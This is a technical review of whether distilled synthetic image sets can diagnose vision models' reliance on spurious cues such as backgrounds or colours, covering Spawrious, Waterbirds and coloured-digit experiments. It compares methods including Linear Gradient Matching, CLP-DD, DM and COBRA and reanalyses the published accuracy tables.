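The distilled sets rank the backbones' accuracy on the changed landscapes in the same order as the full data, with DINO-v2 first, then CLIP, EVA-02 and MoCo-v3. However, all three sets of real photographs also give this order. Random photographs need no optimisation, and centroids need only one pass of the training data through the backbone.

The distilled sets also predict full-data accuracy no better than neighbours or centroids do. Their average error over the four backbones is 6.7 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for neighbours, 6.3 for centroids and 8.8 for random photographs. Their largest error is on EVA-02, which looks almost as bad as MoCo-v3 at 36.5% but is level with CLIP when trained on the full data.

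The agreement may arise partly because, in most cases, a set with one photograph per class shows every breed in its usual landscape. If 92% of the pictures show the usual landscape, four random photographs, one per breed, will all show it about 72% of the time. The probe then has no example that separates the dog from the landscape, so which one it uses depends mainly on how strongly the backbone encodes each. The synthetic images are supposed to reveal this same property.

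Distillation normally has a clear advantage over real photographs. Averaged over the four backbones, it reached 87.2% on ImageNet-100, against 80.6% for centroids, and 69.9% on Stanford Dogs, against 58.1%. On Spawrious the advantage disappears. Cazenavette and colleagues suggest that the synthetic data may reflect the models' biases and have overfitted to the backgrounds. This is plausible because the optimisation concentrates whatever separates the classes, and the backgrounds separate them very well in the training data. But the four classes may also be so easy to tell apart that a good real photograph leaves little to improve. Accuracy on images with the same backgrounds as in training would help decide between these explanations.

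### What the synthetic images show

The images from DINO-v2 show recognisable dogs, while those from MoCo-v3 show only landscapes. Cazenavette and colleagues think this difference may help explain why MoCo-v3 does so badly on the test set.

The synthetic images could show whether a backbone encodes the dog or the landscape more strongly, which the centroids cannot show. Each centroid is a real photograph containing both, so it looks much the same in either case. The optimisation can leave the dog out of a synthetic image, and it seems to have done so with MoCo-v3.

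However, the paper's figure shows only DINO-v2 and MoCo-v3, the best and worst backbones, so it can't establish whether the images distinguish degrees of shortcut reliance. CLIP and EVA-02 would be a harder test. Both scored about 50% on the full data, so their probes probably use a mixture of dog and landscape. If their distilled images showed clear dogs, a person would miss a serious shortcut, and if they showed only landscapes, a person couldn't tell them apart from MoCo-v3's. The researchers refer readers to their project page for the other distilled sets but do not discuss what these two backbones produced on Spawrious.

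The comparison also lacks a control. Each backbone produces images in its own style, even on ordinary ImageNet classes, so MoCo-v3 might render dogs poorly whatever the background. Distilling the same four breeds with the landscapes mixed evenly across them would test this. If MoCo-v3 then produced recognisable dogs, the planted link between breed and background would explain why the original images lacked them.

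The results on Stanford Dogs partly provide such a control. A probe trained on one image per breed, distilled with MoCo-v3, reached 69.6% accuracy, close to the 72.3% from the full data. The method can therefore put information about breeds into MoCo-v3 images when no landscape competes with it. But a probe can use patterns that people don't recognise, so we can't infer from this accuracy whether the dogs would be visible.

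### Waterbirds and constant guessing

On Waterbirds, the distilled sets appear to do much better than real photographs. The table again shows test accuracy in per cent.

| Training images for the probe | DINO-v2 | CLIP | EVA-02 | MoCo-v3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 95.5 ± 0.1 | 86.0 ± 0.1 | 90.4 ± 0.2 | 74.3 ± 0.1 | 86.5 |
| Distilled | 82.1 ± 2.9 | 77.9 ± 0.2 | 78.0 ± 0.8 | 77.8 ± 0.0 | 79.0 |
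| Neighbour | 67.3 ± 5.8 | 74.6 ± 6.5 | 74.3 ± 3.3 | 45.2 ± 11.4 | 65.3 |
| Centroid | 65.7 ± 3.4 | 69.8 ± 8.6 | 64.6 ± 7.9 | 62.0 ± 5.2 | 65.5 |
| Random | 57.1 ± 8.6 | 71.9 ± 4.5 | 59.8 ± 13.3 | 67.4 ± 5.7 | 64.0 |

Landbirds make up 77.8% of the test set (4,510 of 5,794 images), so a classifier that labeled every image "landbird" would score 77.8%. Three of the four distilled results are within 0.2 points of that score. The MoCo-v3 probes score exactly 77.8%, with no measurable spread between runs.

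Each of these three probes probably gives the same answer for almost every picture. This is an inference from overall accuracy, because Cazenavette and colleagues do not report accuracy for the separate groups of birds and backgrounds. Other combinations, such as 80% of landbirds and 70% of waterbirds correct, would give the same total. But three different backbones are unlikely to all arrive at such a combination, and the lack of any spread for MoCo-v3 makes it even less likely. Giving the same answer almost every time would also explain how one synthetic image per class could beat the full data on MoCo-v3.

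If the inference is right, the three results don't show whether the probes rely on backgrounds, because a probe that always predicts "landbird" uses neither the background nor the bird. DINO-v2 is an exception. Its distilled set reached 82.1% accuracy, and even a probe that classified every landbird correctly would have to classify about 19% of the waterbirds correctly to match that.

The argument depends on the paper reporting plain accuracy over the test images. Sagawa and colleagues instead averaged the accuracies of the four groups, weighted by each group's share of the training data. With that weighting, constant guessing would score 76.8% and a probe that used only the background would score 95%, so DINO-v2's 95.5% on the full data would not be evidence of robustness. The cluster at 77.8% fits plain accuracy better. If the paper did report plain accuracy, the DINO-v2 probe trained on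 the full data must have learned a good deal about the birds, because it would have classified about 59% of waterbirds on land correctly even if all of its errors fell on that group.

Sagawa and colleagues' results show that high average accuracy can hide poor accuracy on one group. When they fine-tuned a ResNet50 on Waterbirds for one pass through the data, its weighted average accuracy was 93.8%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four groups was only 6.7%. After 300 passes, these rose to 97.3% and 60.0%. The researchers trained the whole network, so the numbers may not apply to probes, but the improvement is consistent with the earlier argument that longer training can reduce reliance on a misleading cue.

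### Why a distilled set might favour landbirds

The unequal class sizes offer a possible explanation for the constant guessing. The earlier derivation assumed classes of equal size, so that everything the classes share cancels out of the gradient. Suppose instead that Linear Gradient Matching draws its real images at random from the Waterbirds training set, where 77% are landbirds. With weights close to zero, the features of the two synthetic images, $s_L$ for landbirds and $s_W$ for waterbirds, should then satisfy

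$$\phi(s_L) - \phi(s_W) \;\propto\; 0.77\,\mu_L - 0.23\,\mu_W = \tfrac{1}{2}(\mu_L - \mu_W) + 0.27\,(\mu_L + \mu_W),$$

where $\mu_L$ and $\mu_W$ are the average features of the two classes. The first term is the difference between the classes, as before. The second contains what landbirds and waterbirds have in common, and it would vanish if the classes were the same size.

A probe trained on these two images gets weights along the same direction. Every real picture has some of the common features, so its "landbird" score rises. If the common part is large compared with the difference between the classes, the probe classifies every picture as a landbird. The constant that the probe adds for each class could partly offset this. Nobody has checked this explanation on the actual images.

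The same effect would also make the synthetic images harder to interpret. The landbird and waterbird images would differ partly in features typical of both classes, and someone comparing them could mistake these features for cues. Drawing equal numbers from each class would avoid the problem. Spawrious has equal numbers of each breed, so its results are not affected.

### Stopping by test accuracy

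Cazenavette and colleagues stop training a probe when its test accuracy has not improved for 50 passes through the training images. On ordinary datasets, this tends to inflate the results slightly. Here the test images have the changed backgrounds, so the stopping rule uses information about the shift that the probe is supposed to handle. Training continues if it makes the probe rely less on the background, but ends if it makes the probe rely on it more, because test accuracy then falls. The published accuracies may therefore understate how much an ordinary developer's probe would rely on the background.

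Lynch and colleagues avoided this by choosing their settings on held-out images with the same landscapes as the training images. Waterbirds comes with a validation set of 1,199 images, in which each class is split almost evenly between land and water backgrounds, so the settings could have been chosen without the test images.

The rule also means that a probe can stop after far less training on a distilled set than on the full Waterbirds data. Probes train in batches of 100 images, so 50 passes through two synthetic images take 50 weight updates, while 50 passes through the full data take 2,400. Stopping this early could contribute to the cluster at 77.8%, because a probe that happened to start by classifying nearly every image as a landbird would stop there if its first 50 updates brought no improvement.

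Every row in the tables used this rule, so the comparison between synthetic and real images is probably more reliable than the absolute numbers. The comparison with the full data is less reliable because the number of updates differed.

### The same data with other settings

Peng and colleagues used Spawrious and Waterbirds to evaluate CLP-DD, their method that computes a fully trained probe at every step. They also report results for Linear Gradient Matching without the randomly altered copies of each synthetic image.

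| Dataset and method | DINO-v2 | CLIP | EVA-02 | MoCo-v3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spawrious, CLP-DD | 78.3 ± 2.2 | 42.7 ± 4.8 | 37.4 ± 3.5 | 33.2 ± 2.7 | 47.9 |
| Spawrious, gradient matching without copies | 57.2 ± 6.8 | 26.1 ± 6.7 | 28.7 ± 2.1 | 22.6 ± 4.3 | 33.6 |
| Waterbirds, CLP-DD | 80.0 ± 2.3 | 75.4 ± 0.3 | 79.6 ± 0.4 | 78.5 ± 0.4 | 78.3 |
| Waterbirds, gradient matching without copies | 58.3 ± 3.2 | 64.1 ± 2.2 | 64.8 ± 1.8 | 63.4 ± 1.6 | 62.6 |

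On Spawrious, CLP-DD gives almost the same accuracies as Linear Gradient Matching with copies and ranks the backbones in the same order. Two quite different optimisations and three selections of real photographs therefore give the same order, which makes it more likely that the order reflects the backbones rather than a quirk of one method.

The later paper does not independently replicate the 2025 results, though. Its Spawrious and Waterbirds figures for the full data, the real photographs and gradient matching with copies match those of Cazenavette and colleagues to the decimal, including the spreads. Yet Peng and colleagues describe training the probes differently, with 500 passes and a much higher learning rate. They also define the neighbour baseline by closeness to their own synthetic images, which should usually select different photographs. New experiments would be very unlikely to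 reproduce every digit, so these figures were probably carried over from the first paper.

Distilled accuracy depends heavily on the settings. Without copies, the average on Spawrious falls from 48.3% to 33.6%. CLIP, EVA-02 and MoCo-v3 are all close to the 25% expected from guessing, although CLIP and EVA-02 reach about 50% when trained on the full data. Someone using this version as a diagnostic would conclude that three of the four backbones are useless once the landscapes change. DINO-v2 still ranks first, but its accuracy drops from 80.8% to 57.2%.

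Leaving out the copies may make the images worse training data overall, rather than more biased towards landscapes, since it also reduced accuracy on ImageNet-100, which has no planted misleading backgrounds. If Peng and colleagues kept the real batches the same size as the synthetic ones, removing the copies also reduced each real batch on Spawrious from 40 photographs to four. Many batches would then have lacked at least one breed, making the optimisation target much noisier.

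The Waterbirds results for CLP-DD do not cluster at 77.8%. This fits the class-size explanation, because CLP-DD draws the same number of real images from each class. The results of gradient matching without copies fit it less well, since they are far below 77.8% even though the classes are just as unequal. Noise from very small batches may explain these low results, but that is a guess.

In the two-backbone example, CLP-DD had the advantage of learning from bias-conflicting images that a trained probe misclassifies. Spawrious is a poor test of this because the images that break its usual pairing of dog and landscape show a neutral beach. A probe that relies mainly on the landscape can still classify a beach picture correctly using whatever it has learned about the dog, so the picture has less influence on the optimisation. Waterbirds would be a better test because it has bias-conflicting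 images, but the average accuracies can't show whether CLP-DD did better on them.

The results also depend on the dataset. With full data, CLIP and EVA-02 are level on Spawrious, but EVA-02 is 4.4 points ahead on Waterbirds. Within Spawrious, the ResNet50 that Lynch and colleagues trained in the ordinary way scored from 53% to 84%, depending on the version, and they offer no theoretical reason why some versions are harder. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the methods that best reduced shortcut reliance on one benchmark did poorly on another. They recommend choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to one's own problem.

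## Experiments that vary the strength of the misleading cue

In Spawrious and Waterbirds, the link between background and class has only one strength. Since 2024, several groups have planted a colour, background or corruption in training images and varied how often it agrees with the label. They wanted distilled sets that train better classifiers, and none proposed using the sets for diagnosis. But each study also trained an ordinary network on the full data, so we know how much that network depends on the cue and can check whether the distilled set would have correctly diagnosed that dependence.

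If a network trained on a distilled set depends on the cue much more than the ordinary network does, distillation has amplified the bias, and a developer who used the set for diagnosis would get a false alarm. If it depends on the cue much less, distillation has suppressed the bias, and the developer would miss a real shortcut.

These studies train whole networks, mostly small convolutional ones, from random weights. They are evidence about distillation in general, and only indirectly about Linear Gradient Matching on fixed backbones.

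### Coloured digits at six levels of alignment

Two groups published the first measurements in 2024. In *Exploring the Impact of Dataset Bias on Dataset Distillation*, the researchers assigned each handwritten digit a colour and built six training sets, in which between 0% and 100% of the images are bias-aligned, meaning that the digit appears in its assigned colour. They distilled each set to 50 images per class with three methods: DC, a form of gradient matching; DSA, which adds randomly altered copies of the images to DC; and DM, which is distribution matching. The table gives the percentage accuracy on test images in which colour is not linked to the digit.

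| Training images | 0% aligned | 10% | 50% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 99.49 | 99.49 | 99.29 | 98.50 | 95.22 | 8.89 |
| Distilled with DSA | 98.08 | 98.18 | 97.26 | 95.34 | 84.29 | 1.44 |
| Distilled with DC | 97.33 | 97.72 | 93.77 | 86.87 | 65.10 | 0.23 |
| Distilled with DM | 97.42 | 97.32 | 94.03 | 74.15 | 12.92 | 6.45 |

At 95% alignment, the colours hardly harm the ordinary network's performance. A developer who judged the network by a distilled set would find a mild dependence on colour with DSA, a serious one with DC and an almost total one with DM. The training data are identical in all three cases, so the differences come from the distillation methods.

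The test set probably contains few or no bias-aligned images, because DC's score at 100% is only 0.23%. If the test digits had random colours, about one in ten would have the usual colour of its class, and a network that used only colour would score about 10%.

The results fit the prediction from the two-backbone example, where the alarm was false when the correlation was strong and correct when the correlation was total. Networks trained on the distilled sets score 1 to 2 points below the ordinary network at 0% alignment. The gap is 11 to 82 points at 95% alignment and 2 to 9 points at 100%, where the ordinary network also fails.

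A short calculation suggests why DM does worst. Suppose that a share $p$ of each class has the usual colour and the other images spread evenly over the remaining nine colours. A class then shows its own colour more often than any other class does, by

$$p - \frac{1-p}{9}.$$

This difference is 0 at 10% alignment, 0.78 at 80%, 0.94 at 95% and 1 at 100%. The average colour of a class therefore barely changes between 95% and 100%, although the ordinary network goes from nearly ignoring colour to depending on it. DM matches class averages in the feature spaces of untrained networks, which fits its low accuracy at both levels. Its synthetic images also look similar at 95% and 100%. The digits of a class share one colour at 100%, and Cui and colleagues found that DM gave every digit its usual colour at 95% too.

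DC and DSA also compare gradients at later stages of training, when bias-conflicting images have more influence. This may be why they preserve more of the digits' shape. Linear Gradient Matching uses untrained classifiers, so it is closer to DM in this respect.

### How the size of the set changes the result

In the other 2024 study, Cui and colleagues reported that networks trained on distilled sets with 10 images per class lost more than 50 points to the colour link at 95% alignment. DSA lost only about 14 points in the experiment above, which used 50 images per class. Cui and colleagues' full results at 95% alignment show how much the size of the distilled set matters.

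| Training images | 1 per class | 10 per class | 50 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random real digits | 19.9 | 17.4 | 27.2 |
| Distilled with DM | 25.3 | 19.6 | 23.8 |
| Distilled with DSA | 25.9 | 27.3 | 68.5 |
| Distilled with trajectory matching | 29.2 | 47.7 | 33.9 |
| Distilled with DM, no colour link | 87.3 | 95.6 | 97.2 |

With 50 images per class, DSA reaches 68.5%, so set size explains much of the disagreement. That is still about 16 points below the other study's 84.29%. Different starting images may explain some of the remaining gap. Cui and colleagues started from random noise to avoid introducing bias, while the other group says only that it used the default settings.

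The two DM results, 23.8% and 12.92%, are easier to reconcile. If a tenth of the digits in Cui and colleagues' test set have their usual colour and none in the other group's do, 12.92% accuracy on bias-conflicting images corresponds to about 21.6% on a test set with evenly distributed colours, which is close to the 23.8% result.

At one image per class, the size that Cazenavette and colleagues used for diagnosis, every distillation method scored between 20% and 30%. A single image per class can't show both the usual pairing of cue and class and the exceptions to it. Each of these scores would falsely suggest that the ordinary network relied heavily on the cue, when it lost only about 4 points.

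A warning of shortcut reliance becomes more justified as fewer training images go against the misleading cue. With 50 images per class, DSA's accuracy fell from 68.5% at 95% alignment to 30.9% at 98% and 14.5% at 99%. Nam and colleagues' ordinary network scored 50.34% at 99% alignment, so it did rely on the shortcut at that level, although DSA's result would still overstate how much.

Zhou, Fang and colleagues (2024) independently confirmed the amplification in *FairDD*, using digits with 90% alignment. They measured the equalised-odds gap, the largest difference in accuracy between digits of the same class in different colours. Training on the full data gave a gap of 10.10, and training on ten images per class from DM gave 100.0, which means that the network always recognised some digit in one colour and never in another. DM's accuracy was 25.01%, 56.84% and 78.04% with 10, 50 and 100 images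 per class, compared with 97.71% when training on the full data, so even the largest set overstated the dependence on colour.

Small sets of real images have a similar problem. At 95% alignment and ten images per class, randomly chosen real digits did about as badly as digits from DM, so a set can exaggerate a cue without any optimisation. Selecting the images by a score may not help. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) found that widely used scores for choosing small subsets depend largely on the spurious features.

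On some photographs, though, a random selection reproduces the bias of a network trained on the full data better than a distilled set does. On CelebA's celebrity faces, Zhou and colleagues measured a gap of 24.85 with the full data, 22.88 with 50 random photographs per class and 40.26 with 50 images distilled by DM. This is another reason to compare any distilled set with real images before attributing its bias to the model.

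### Why the exceptions disappear

Cui and colleagues give two reasons for the amplification. First, when 95% of the images are bias-aligned, a selection of ten per class may well contain no exceptions. Second, networks learn colour easily, so the optimisation can reach good accuracy by relying mostly on colour.

The first reason applies to random real images. Increasing a class from ten images to 50 lowers the chance that it has no exceptions from about 60% to about 8%. Distillation generates images instead of choosing them, and it removes exceptions more thoroughly than chance would. The researchers found no digit in an unusual colour among the 100 images that DM produced at ten per class. A random sample of 100 digits would contain about five, with a less than 1% chance of containing none.

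Zhou and colleagues derived a formula that helps to explain this. Moslemi, Hosseini Dashtbayaz and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment*, reached the same result. For a method that matches averages by squared distance, the average features of the synthetic images in class $y$ should converge to

$$\Phi^{*}_{y} = \sum_{a} \pi_{a|y}\, \Phi_{a|y},$$

where $\pi_{a|y}$ is the share of group $a$ in the class and $\Phi_{a|y}$ is that group's average. With 95% of the zeros in red, the red zeros contribute 95% of the target. The optimisation could meet it by making 5% of the images a different colour. But it could also make every zero red and shift each one slightly, since the average is the same.

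Moslemi and colleagues also examine how poorly the target represents a rare group. With two groups, the distance from the rare group's average to the target equals the majority's share times the distance between the two groups' averages. A cue that the features encode strongly therefore does more harm than one they encode weakly, even when both have the same number of exceptions.

*Dataset Distillation Efficiently Encodes Low-Dimensional Representations from Gradient-Based Learning of Non-Linear Tasks* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that distilled images preserve the few directions in feature space that matter most for the task. In its experiments on real data, sets that preserved these directions better also trained more accurate networks. A strong cue, such as a colour that nearly always predicts the label, is useful for the training task even if it isn't part of what the label means,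 so we should expect distillation to keep it.

The second reason, that colour is easy to learn, fits evidence on what distilled sets store. In *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used ordinary CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They compared networks trained on distilled sets with two kinds of network of similar accuracy, one trained on all the real images but stopped early, the other trained on a small random subset. Under all four distillation methods tested, the predictions of the networks trained on distilled sets agreed more with those of the early-stopped networks than with those of the networks trained on the random subset.

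Yang and colleagues also trained a network on real images for 300 steps. After step 150, it stopped improving on the distilled images but continued to improve on real test images. Distilled sets seem to contain mostly what a network learns early in training. If networks learn colour before shape, distilled sets should overrepresent colour, but the study included no misleading cue and did not test this.

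Trajectory matching, the method of *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories* (2022), should be less prone to this problem because it imitates a longer stretch of training. Yang and colleagues found that its sets correspond to a network stopped after about 90 steps, against 35 for gradient matching and 40 for distribution matching. On Cui and colleagues' coloured digits, it did best at ten images per class, with 47.7%, but at 50 per class it fell to 33.9%, well behind DSA. Imitating longer training therefore does not reliably prevent a false alarm.

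### Corruption cues and missed shortcuts

Cui and colleagues again found amplification in clothing images with misleading backgrounds, but they found the opposite in photographs with misleading corruptions. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, most photographs in each class share one kind of corruption, such as noise or blur. This link between class and corruption reduced accuracy more for networks trained on the full data than for those trained on distilled sets.

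The first group found the same effect with 50 images per class. The table gives percentage accuracy on that group's version of the dataset.

| Training images | 0% aligned | 50% | 95% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 73.77 | 67.13 | 37.34 | 24.55 |
| Distilled with DC | 41.68 | 36.76 | 27.61 | 25.99 |
| Distilled with DSA | 49.52 | 42.86 | 34.24 | 33.31 |
| Distilled with DM | 52.29 | 47.47 | 38.23 | 36.68 |

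As alignment rises from 0% to 100%, the ordinary network loses 49 points of accuracy, while networks trained on distilled sets lose about 16. A developer who used the distilled sets for diagnosis would mistake a severe shortcut for a modest problem. The networks trained on distilled sets start from much lower accuracy, which limits how many points they can lose, but this doesn't explain the whole difference. The network trained on the DM set keeps 70% of its original accuracy, while the ordinary network keeps a third.

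Cui and colleagues assume, without testing it, that distillation blends many photographs into each synthetic image, so noise and similar damage average out. This is plausible for random noise, which differs from one photograph to the next. But in the first group's version, the cats have altered brightness, the deer altered contrast and the trucks altered saturation. These changes affect every photograph of a class in much the same way, so averaging would preserve them. Per-class accuracy could show whether the distilled sets lost only the random kinds of damage, but the published results average over all ten classes.

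Suppression is also incomplete. When the first group made the corruptions stronger, a complete link reduced DM's accuracy by about 16 points, compared with 7 points for the mildest corruptions. A different cue in the same photographs can have the opposite result. Moslemi and colleagues made most images grey in some classes and left most in colour in the others. With 90% alignment, the gap between grey and coloured test images was 48.96 on the full data and 73.22 with 50 images per class from DM. A developer would need to know what kind of cue is involved to predict whether a distilled set is likely to exaggerate or miss a shortcut, but the diagnosis was supposed to reveal the kind of cue.

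### Gradual changes in the cue

The 2026 experiments give the most detailed measurements so far. Moslemi and colleagues reused the grey and coloured photographs and increased the majority's share of each class in small steps. The table shows equalised-odds gaps at 50 images per class. IDC is another form of gradient matching.

| Training images | 60% majority | 70% | 80% | 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
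| Full data | 14.13 | 26.27 | 42.73 | 52.60 |
| Distilled with DC | 32.24 | 57.29 | 70.43 | 76.38 |
| Distilled with DM | 27.05 | 43.53 | 61.94 | 78.54 |
| Distilled with IDC | 34.50 | 55.53 | 70.63 | 73.13 |

Every distilled set exaggerates the gap, but the gaps increase in the same order as on the full data. This is the best evidence that distilled sets could rank datasets by the severity of a shortcut, even when the size of the gap is wrong. The comparison would have to use the same method, set size and kind of cue, because a gap of about 55 on a distilled set corresponds to a true gap of 26 with IDC at 70% and of 34 with DM at 75%.

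The researchers then fixed the majority's share at 80% and made the difference between the groups easier to see. They first swapped the colour channels in one group's images, then added a diagonal line, then noise and a second line, and finally rotated and inverted the images. When the groups looked identical, all gaps were zero. With only the colour channels swapped, the gap was 27.30 on the full data and 46.13 with DM. With all the changes, it was 59.00 on the full data, 74.90 with DM, 61.40 with DC and 57.43 with IDC. DC and IDC, the two forms of gradient matching, came close to the full-data gap once the ordinary network depended heavily on the cue, much as in the experiment with fully aligned digits.

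Training a second, different network on the synthetic images doesn't rule out a false alarm. Moslemi and colleagues used DM with a small convolutional network to distil digits on coloured backgrounds, then trained other architectures on the result. Two larger standard networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, had gaps of 100, the same as the original architecture, whereas training on the full data gave a gap of only 10.30. The background was evidently present in the pixels, but an ordinary network trained on the full data hardly used it.

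### What happens when researchers correct the bias

Cui and colleagues reduce amplification by giving unusual images more weight during distillation. They first train an auxiliary network that places images with the same biased feature close together. Bias-aligned images then form dense clusters, and exceptions lie in sparser regions. They estimate the density around an image $x$ as

$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} K\big(\lVert \Phi(x) - \Phi(x_i)\rVert\big),$$

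where $\Phi$ gives an image's position in the auxiliary network's feature space and $K$ is a bell-shaped function that gives nearby images more influence. They derive each image's weight from $1/\hat{f}(x)$, so the method needs no labels for the cue.

At 95% alignment and 50 images per class, this correction raised accuracy on the coloured digits from 23.8% to 91.5% for DM and from 68.5% to 94.0% for DSA. It did not change DM's accuracy when digit and colour were unrelated, and it raised accuracy by only 1.5 points on the corrupted photographs, where there was no amplification to correct. The training data evidently contained enough exceptions to the link between digit and colour for a classifier trained on a distilled set to learn the digits' shapes, but uncorrected DM had discarded those exceptions.

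But with one image per class, the correction raised accuracy only from 25.3% to 32.2%. A developer who wanted to avoid false alarms this way would therefore need a larger set, which takes longer to inspect.

Correcting the bias after distillation works less well. Cui and colleagues applied SelecMix, a method that reduces bias by training on mixtures of selected images, to the 50 images per class from DM. Accuracy rose from 23.8% to 53.7%, compared with over 85% for standard training on the full data. They attribute the shortfall to the lack of exceptions in the synthetic set, since the method needs them to work. Their absence also means that such a set can't show a developer whether the original data contained any.

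Another of their experiments bears on whether a distilled set reflects the bias of the particular network used to make it. If it does, a less biased network should yield synthetic images that train less biased classifiers. The researchers used SelecMix to train less biased networks on the real images, then ran trajectory matching on those networks. Accuracy rose from 33.9% to 52.1% at 50 images per class, but fell from 47.7% to 29.9% at ten. They note that the final SelecMix networks perform well, and blame the drop on the unstable course of the networks' training.

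Moslemi and colleagues propose COBRA, which gives every group in a class the same weight. It replaces the target in the earlier formula with the plain average of the group averages,

$$m_y = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a} \Phi_{a|y},$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of groups. A group that makes up 0.5% of a class then counts as much as one that makes up 99.5%. The table compares equalised-odds gaps for the full data and for 100 images per class from DM, with and without COBRA. The share is the proportion of training images that belong to the largest group in their class.

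| Dataset and cue | Largest group's share | Full data | DM | DM with COBRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, colour of the digit | 90% | 10.06 | 100.0 | 7.62 |
| Digits, colour of the background | 90% | 10.30 | 100.0 | 7.58 |
| Clothing, colour of the item | 90% | 78.40 | 100.0 | 24.17 |
| Clothing, colour of the background | 90% | 90.60 | 100.0 | 22.40 |
| Photographs, grey or coloured | 90% | 48.96 | 82.87 | 9.37 |
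| Faces labelled by age (UTKFace), race | 35–63% | 43.60 | 48.83 | 32.33 |
| Faces labelled by age (BFFHQ), gender | 99.5% | 64.00 | 63.47 | 7.87 |

In the first four rows, DM gives the maximum gap whether the ordinary network hardly uses the colour or depends on it heavily, so a developer could not use its distilled sets to tell these cases apart. COBRA's gaps happen to be close to the ordinary network's on digits but are far too small on clothing.

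The last row is the clearest case of an uncorrected set giving the right diagnosis. Nearly all of BFFHQ's training photographs show young women or old men, so age and gender are almost perfectly linked. The uncorrected set should therefore represent the ordinary network well, and its gap is within a point of the full data's. The match depends on the size of the set, however, since DM gave a gap of only 44.80 at ten images per class.

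COBRA reduces the gap on BFFHQ to 7.87 and raises accuracy from 65.8% to 74.2%. The corrected set is better for training a classifier but worse for diagnosis, because a network trained on it no longer behaves like one trained on the original data. A developer who distilled the data with such a correction and then checked for a gender shortcut would find little sign of one, even though the classifier already in use had a gap of 64.

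A small gap can also come from a network that has learned almost nothing, so a gap is hard to interpret without the accuracy. On BFFHQ, uncorrected IDC at 100 images per class gave a gap of only 7.12, but its accuracy was 51.1%, barely better than guessing on a balanced two-class test. When Moslemi and colleagues combined COBRA with trajectory matching, the gap fell from 32.96 to 9.12, but accuracy also fell, from 61.64% to 51.86%.

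Unlike density-based weighting, COBRA needs a group label for each training image. Developers who have these labels have already identified the cue and can directly compare their own classifier's accuracy across the groups.

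## Whether a shortcut can be read off the synthetic images

The experiments with coloured digits and grey photographs tested what a distilled set contained by training a network on it. A developer who wants a quick diagnosis will usually look at the images instead. This works only if the cue is recognisable and the viewer, whether a person or another model, can name it without knowing it in advance. Nobody appears to have tested this for distilled sets. The closest evidence comes from studies of what synthetic images store, and from tests in which people tried to interpret other synthesised images and explanations.

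### How the settings change what a person sees

Cazenavette and colleagues show synthetic images of ImageNet-100's pineapple class made without each of their measures against overfitting. Without the pyramid, the image fills with high-frequency patterns and loses coherence, but the accuracy of probes on the same backbone falls by only 1.5 points. Without the randomly altered copies, the images become blobs of colour with a hint of geometry, and accuracy falls to 68.6%.

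Even the blobs contain a lot of information, although a person would recognise next to nothing in them. They are slightly better training data than random photographs: probes trained on one random real photograph per class average 64.3%, where guessing among the 100 classes would give 1%.

Every version used the same backbones and photographs, so what the backbones encode about pineapples cannot have changed. An unreadable synthetic image is therefore not evidence that a backbone lacks the object's features. For Spawrious, this weakens half of the published interpretation, because the absence of dogs from MoCo-v3's images is only weak evidence about whether MoCo-v3 encodes dogs. The visible landscapes are still evidence that it encodes landscapes.

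CLP-DD's highly textured, unnatural images are another example. They give 68.2% accuracy on the full ImageNet, averaged over four backbones, against 67.8% for Linear Gradient Matching. Peng and colleagues expected the images to look unnatural because the method optimises for the probe's performance, not realism, and they judge the images by accuracy for the same reason. The paper prints examples only from ImageNet-100, so it doesn't show how the dogs and landscapes of Spawrious look under this method.

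The colours in the images also depend partly on the settings. When Cazenavette and colleagues optimised the images in ordinary colours instead of decorrelated ones, the pineapple came out oversaturated and with a lot of blue, though average accuracy fell by only 0.7 points. Someone who saw that version might suspect that the backbone associates pineapples with sky or water. Suppressing such biases makes sense when the images are used for training, but a developer diagnosing the backbone may want to find them.

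The pyramid might favour backgrounds, because broad areas of colour form first. A snowfield or a desert consists mostly of such areas, whereas telling a labrador from a bulldog takes finer structure. DINO-v2 produced recognisable dogs with the same pyramid, so this can't explain the whole difference between the two backbones. But it could make a backbone that relies only mildly on backgrounds seem to rely on them heavily. Distilling Spawrious with and without the pyramid would test this.

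### What the images store

Even a readable synthetic image can mislead. Cazenavette and colleagues distilled ArtBench, a collection of artworks in ten styles, using DINO-v1, an older backbone trained only on ImageNet. They then found the real artwork closest to each synthetic image in the backbone's feature space. For Realism, Renaissance and Romanticism, the synthetic images are colourful, but the closest real ones are black and white. A person looking at the synthetic images would probably have listed colour as a cue for these styles, but the backbone may have made little use of it.

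However, the closest real image may not be very close, because the synthetic fruit images mostly lay at or beyond the edge of their class. The plot behind that finding shows only two dimensions of DINO-v2's feature space, the two along which the photographs vary most. An image that lies outside its class in these two dimensions also lies outside it in the full space, so the images could be more unusual than the plot shows, but not less.

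Yang and colleagues got a different result with CIFAR-10. They computed features with a ResNet-18 trained on real photographs, and most of their distilled images lay within the clusters of real images of the same class. Their images came from methods for networks trained from scratch, which may explain the difference. They also used a different plotting technique, UMAP, which preserves neighbourhoods better than distances and so tends to put an outlying image next to the nearest cluster.

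Their study is the most detailed examination of individual distilled images so far. They used 100 images, ten per class, from each of four methods: end-to-end optimisation, gradient matching, trajectory matching and distribution matching. A network trained on real photographs correctly classified all the images from end-to-end optimisation and trajectory matching, and 70 to 80% of the others, so a model can recognise the class of an image that people find uninterpretable. But the developer already knows the class, and the result does not show whether the network recognised it from the object or from the background.

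Some distilled images contain pixel values outside the range that a screen can display. Clipping the end-to-end images to that range reduced the accuracy of networks trained on them from 58% to 44%, so a person who views such an image on a screen doesn't see everything that trains the network. Linear Gradient Matching avoids this problem because its squashing function keeps every pixel in range.

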